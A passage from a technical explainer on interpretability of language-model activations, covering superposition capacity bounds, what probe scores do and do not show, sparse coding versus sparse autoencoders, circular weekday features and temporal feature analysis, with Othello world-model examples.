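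x = Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Here z lists the strengths of m hidden causes, and aᵢ is the direction of the i-th cause. At most k of the strengths are non-zero. The activation x has d numbers, and superposition means that m is larger than d.

### How many features fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that x = Az. Linear accessibility means that for each cause there is a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with x is close to zᵢ. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a probe also picks up the other causes:

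bᵢ · x = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over all other causes j

If bᵢ · aᵢ is 1, the remaining sum is the error. With k active causes of strength at most 1, the error stays below ε if every overlap bᵢ · aⱼ with j ≠ i is smaller than ε/k. About k² log m / ε² dimensions are enough, because random directions then have overlaps this small. Garg and colleagues also prove that, for a linear decoder, d must grow at least as fast as (k² / log k) log(m/k). A decoder that can use any calculation needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions.

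The required number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so a model can store exponentially more features than it has dimensions. But doubling k, the number of features active at once, requires nearly four times as many dimensions if probes are to read every feature.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features, 100 of them active at once. Nonlinear decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear decoding about 20,000, while a typical transformer has 4,096. By the same formulas, 4,096 dimensions would allow about 38 active features with linear decoding and about 545 with nonlinear decoding. These numbers are rough because the unknown constants in the formulas are set to 1. The bounds also require decoding to work for every possible combination of active features, whereas a model only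 has to handle the combinations that occur in text.

The limit still applies to a probe with an added offset and ReLU, because neither changes which activations score higher than others. It also applies to each latent of a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, which is computed the same way. The proof does not cover TopK SAEs, which keep only the largest latents, so each latent's output depends on the others.

The direction that stores a feature can also differ from the direction that reads it. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). The probe vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) read both features perfectly, because each is at right angles to the other feature's storage direction. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the "cat" reading by 1 and doesn't change the "happy" reading. Adding the "cat" probe vector raises "cat" by 1.56 but lowers "happy" by 0.94. This may be one reason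 probes in AxBench detected concepts well but steered poorly. Difference-in-means, which steered better, estimates something closer to the storage direction.

### Whether a good probe score shows a linear representation

A probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing about the property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, conclude that decoding alone is not enough evidence. Their argument starts from a known result about random networks. If a network's random features are rich enough to approximate a property z, then for any error ε there is a width at which some linear probe W achieves

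average of ‖Wx − z‖² ≤ ε

with high probability. With enough dimensions, a good probe score may therefore show only that the network has many varied outputs.

They contrast this with a much stricter condition, called a linear world model, in which x = Wz + c + e, where c is constant and the remainder e is small and uncorrelated with z. They distinguish the two cases by reversing the probe to predict the activation x from the property z. The reverse R² is the share of the activation's variance that z predicts linearly.

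For example, suppose z is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the activation is (z, 4z²). A probe can recover z exactly from the first coordinate. But the reverse R² is only 0.19, because z and z² are uncorrelated over this range and the second coordinate has most of the variance. Steering can also go wrong here. Adding (1, 0) to the activation for z = 0 gives (1, 0), which the probe reads as z = 1. The network's own activation for z = 1 is (1, 4), so later layers receive an activation that the network never produces.

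In a simulation with two hidden numbers and 1,024-dimensional activations, Kutluozen and colleagues found a forward R² of about 1 for both a random network and a trained one. The reverse R² was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for the trained one. When they trained the network without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), its reverse R² fell to 0.78 while its forward R² stayed at 1.

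Real image models were in between. In one pretrained model, probes predicted the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes with an R² of 0.88. The reverse R² was about 35% of the maximum possible for that many properties, compared with 5% for the same model with random weights.

A low reverse score is weak evidence against a world model in the broader sense. A general-purpose model represents many things, so any one set of properties will account for little of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues note that their measure also underrates sparse features and curved representations, and they have not yet applied it to language models. The result mainly weakens claims that rest on decoding alone. The evidence for a world model in OthelloGPT is stronger, because nonlinear probes did far worse on a random network and editing the model's internal representation of the board changed the predicted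 moves.

### Recovering directions without labels

An SAE has to find both the directions and the strengths. Without further assumptions this is impossible, because for any invertible matrix M

x = Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z)

so a different dictionary with different causes explains the same activations equally well. Sparsity can remove the ambiguity, since most choices of M turn a sparse z into one with many non-zero entries.

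If the dictionary is already known, the code is unique as long as no two codes with k active causes give the same activation. The difference between two such codes has at most 2k non-zero entries. A standard condition, the restricted isometry property, therefore requires that for every h with at most 2k non-zero entries

(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Ah‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

for some δ below 1. This means that the dictionary roughly preserves the length of sparse codes and never squashes one to zero.

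A stricter condition is easier to calculate. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. If μ < 1/(2k − 1), minimising the L1 norm finds the right code. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition in its recovery theorem. For k = 50 active features, μ would have to be below about 0.01. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and the closest pair in a large dictionary will be far more similar. Recovery may still work when the condition fails, but this theorem no longer guarantees it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says little is known about whether real SAEs learn dictionaries with unique codes.

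Learning the dictionary as well requires varied data. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the smallest set of features that explains the data is identifiable, even when the features are in superposition and their number is unknown. The conditions include a cap on the number of features in each example and at least as many examples as features. The proof doesn't show that ordinary SAE training will find this set.

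*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true directions minimise the training loss if the SAE is wide enough, no two directions have a positive overlap, and features are so rare that two are almost never active at once. The last condition matters because, in the earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart, one feature shrank and another vanished when both were present. Real activations contain many features at once, so the theorem covers a case far from the one researchers care about.

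An Othello board is also far from sparse, since 64 of Huben's 192 properties are true at any moment, one per square. OthelloGPT's 512 dimensions are more than enough to give every property its own direction without superposition. These conditions are good for a linear probe but poor for an SAE, whose objective favours combining features that often occur together into one latent. This could explain much of the gap between the probes' score of 0.99 and the SAEs' coverage of about 0.5.

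### Familiar causes in new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues study what happens when familiar causes occur together for the first time. In an example with the same three directions, a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), the training data contain causes 1 and 2 together, and causes 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The task is to tell whether z₁ is above 0.5.

The probe vector (1, 0.58) does this perfectly in training. It outputs z₁ when causes 1 and 2 are present, and −z₃, which is never positive, when causes 2 and 3 are present. On the new pair it outputs z₁ − z₃. If z₁ is 0.9 and z₃ is 0.6, the probe outputs 0.3, which is the wrong answer, and nothing in the training data could have revealed the problem.

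An SAE's encoder can fail in the same way, because it also applies fixed weights that suit the combinations it saw in training. The alternative is to solve a small optimisation problem for each activation, finding the code h that minimises

½‖x − Ah‖² + λ‖h‖₁

In the example, the three directions add up to zero, so every exact code has the form (0.9 + t, t, 0.6 + t). The strengths cannot be negative, so t must be at least 0, and the L1 norm is smallest at t = 0. This gives the correct code, (0.9, 0, 0.6), even if the combination is new.

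ISTA, a standard algorithm for this problem, begins with h = 0 and repeats one step:

h ← ReLU(h + η(Aᵀ(x − Ah) − λ))

Each step compares the directions with the part of x that the current code does not reconstruct. With η = 1 and λ close to 0, the first step gives (0.6, 0, 0.15), the second (0.675, 0, 0.45) and the third (0.825, 0, 0.49), moving towards the right answer. The first step alone is an SAE encoder with tied weights, which lacks the later steps that ISTA uses to correct for the overlap between directions.

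Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA, a faster version, on artificial data with up to 10,000 causes. Given the true dictionary, it reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations for every number of causes tested. When it also learned the dictionary, by alternating between codes and directions, it beat linear probes on data with up to 500 causes, by 92% to 83% in one comparison. With many more causes, it learned poor directions and did worse than the probes.

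The researchers then kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced only the encoders with FISTA. This hardly helped, because the directions in those dictionaries were wrong. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* attributes more of the problem to the encoder, arguing that it is too simple to find the usual sparse coding solutions. Both explanations could be right, since an SAE learns its directions and encoder together, and a weak encoder may lead to wrong directions.

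The advice in the title, to stop probing and start coding, goes further than the results support, because the method does not yet learn good dictionaries at large sizes. On eight text classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B, the method averaged 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for probes on raw activations and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. Those datasets hold out no combinations, so they do not test the main claim. Stronger decoders may also find features that the model itself can't use, as Bricken and colleagues feared.

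The same problem could affect evidence for world models. A probe or latent that works on familiar chess openings may rely on which pieces usually appear together.

### Weekdays on a circle

So far each cause has had one direction and one strength. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue that some features need more than one direction. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that are either independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or never active together. A location could split into latitude and longitude if the two are independent, and a dog breed feature could split into separate breeds because they never occur together. A point on a circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other and are usually both nonzero.

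An SAE could represent the plane of a circle with a few latents that are often active together, but the sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE tends to learn many latents in the same plane, each for a different part of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time and looked at the shapes. In GPT-2 they found weekdays, months and years arranged in circles in the right order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score for irreducibility, and few of the other groups were interpretable.

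GPT-2's activations arrange the days of the week in a circle, but the model correctly answered only 8 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, and replacing the position on its circle with another day's position changed its answer accordingly. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation.

At layer 8, where both planes came from, the SAE's plane worked slightly less well than the one fitted to the task. At layer 6, the SAE's plane still worked, while the fitted one had almost no effect. This counts in favour of the unsupervised method, although the researchers still needed the names of the days to place them on the circle.

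It is less clear whether the space between the days means anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

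Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of into the gap between them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, seven latents, one for each day, would describe the states reasonably well, though a list of latents would not show the order of the days.

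Weekdays are discrete, so continuous quantities such as temperature or colour may behave differently. Bhalla and colleagues studied several of these in Llama 3.1 8B, using five SAE designs. The SAEs spread each quantity's curve over many partly redundant latents, whereas ideally a few latents would span the whole curve and be active together. On the curve for years, some latents were active for years ending in a particular digit, while others represented the decade.

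Latents that represent the same curve need not point in similar directions, so Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by how often they turned on together or excluded each other. For colours, weekdays and temperature, this separated the groups more clearly than comparing directions did. One latent may cover only a small range of a continuous state's values, so anyone looking for such a state in a world model should examine groups of latents.

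### What each SAE design assumes

The shape of a concept also affects which SAE can find it. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out the region of activation space where each kind of latent turns on.

| Design | A latent turns on | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those a flat boundary separates from the rest |
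| TopK | When it is among the k strongest | Those that differ in angle and have equal dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Those that distance separates |

Suppose a model stores temperature along a straight line. A ReLU latent can represent "above 20 degrees" but not "between 15 and 20", because its flat boundary crosses the line only once. If the model stores temperature along a curve such as (z, 4z²), a flat boundary can separate any short stretch of the curve from the rest. Curvature that lowers the reverse R² can therefore make individual values easier for a latent to pick out.

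In a test with artificial clusters, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate, but at most 0.5 for a cluster that it could not. In another test, which used concepts with 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k exceeded the concept's number of dimensions. The other designs used more latents for concepts with more dimensions.

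SpaDE, which Hindupur and colleagues designed to handle both problems, had an F1 of 1 for both clusters. They built these tests around the properties SpaDE assumes, so its success was likely. They also warn that it can learn latents that are too specific. A missing latent may therefore reflect the SAE's design, so a researcher who finds no latent for part of a world model should try a different design.

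### States that change over time

Standard SAEs also treat every token separately. Their training loss is a sum over tokens, which Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show is equivalent to assuming

P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) = P(z₁)P(z₂)…P(z_T)

where z_t is now the whole code at token t. Under this assumption, the features at one token say nothing about those at the next, and the expected number of active features never changes. Bricken and colleagues even shuffled the activations before training, so their SAE could not have used the order.

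Language model activations don't behave this way. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of an activation's variance, and that activations varied along more dimensions later in a text. Othello has the same two properties. Most discs keep their colour from one move to the next, and the number of discs rises from 14 after ten moves to 54 after fifty. A TopK SAE must use the same number of active latents for both boards.

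The assumption does not stop an SAE from learning a latent that stays on for a whole paragraph, but nothing in the loss rewards it for doing so. Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts:

x_t = predictable part + new part

An attention layer computes the predictable part from earlier activations, and only the new part has to be sparse. On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs did. The researchers then separated the slowly changing component of the activations from the quickly changing one, and scored each component's similarity to the codes from 0 to 1. For the slow component, the predictable code scored 0.75, while standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37. The predictable code also grouped the tokens of a story by event, while SAE codes mostly grouped them by word.

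In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable code linked the words according to the correct reading, while the SAE codes linked them according to the misleading one. These comparisons somewhat favour the new method because, unlike a standard SAE, it uses earlier tokens. Its attention layer might also compute a connection that the language model never made.

For a world model that changes over time, the method would ideally separate what has stayed the same from what has just changed. In Othello, it would separate the discs already on the board from those that the latest move placed or flipped. But even unchanged discs switch between "mine" and "yours" after every move, so a method that finds only constant features would miss them. It would also have to learn how the state changes from one move to the next.
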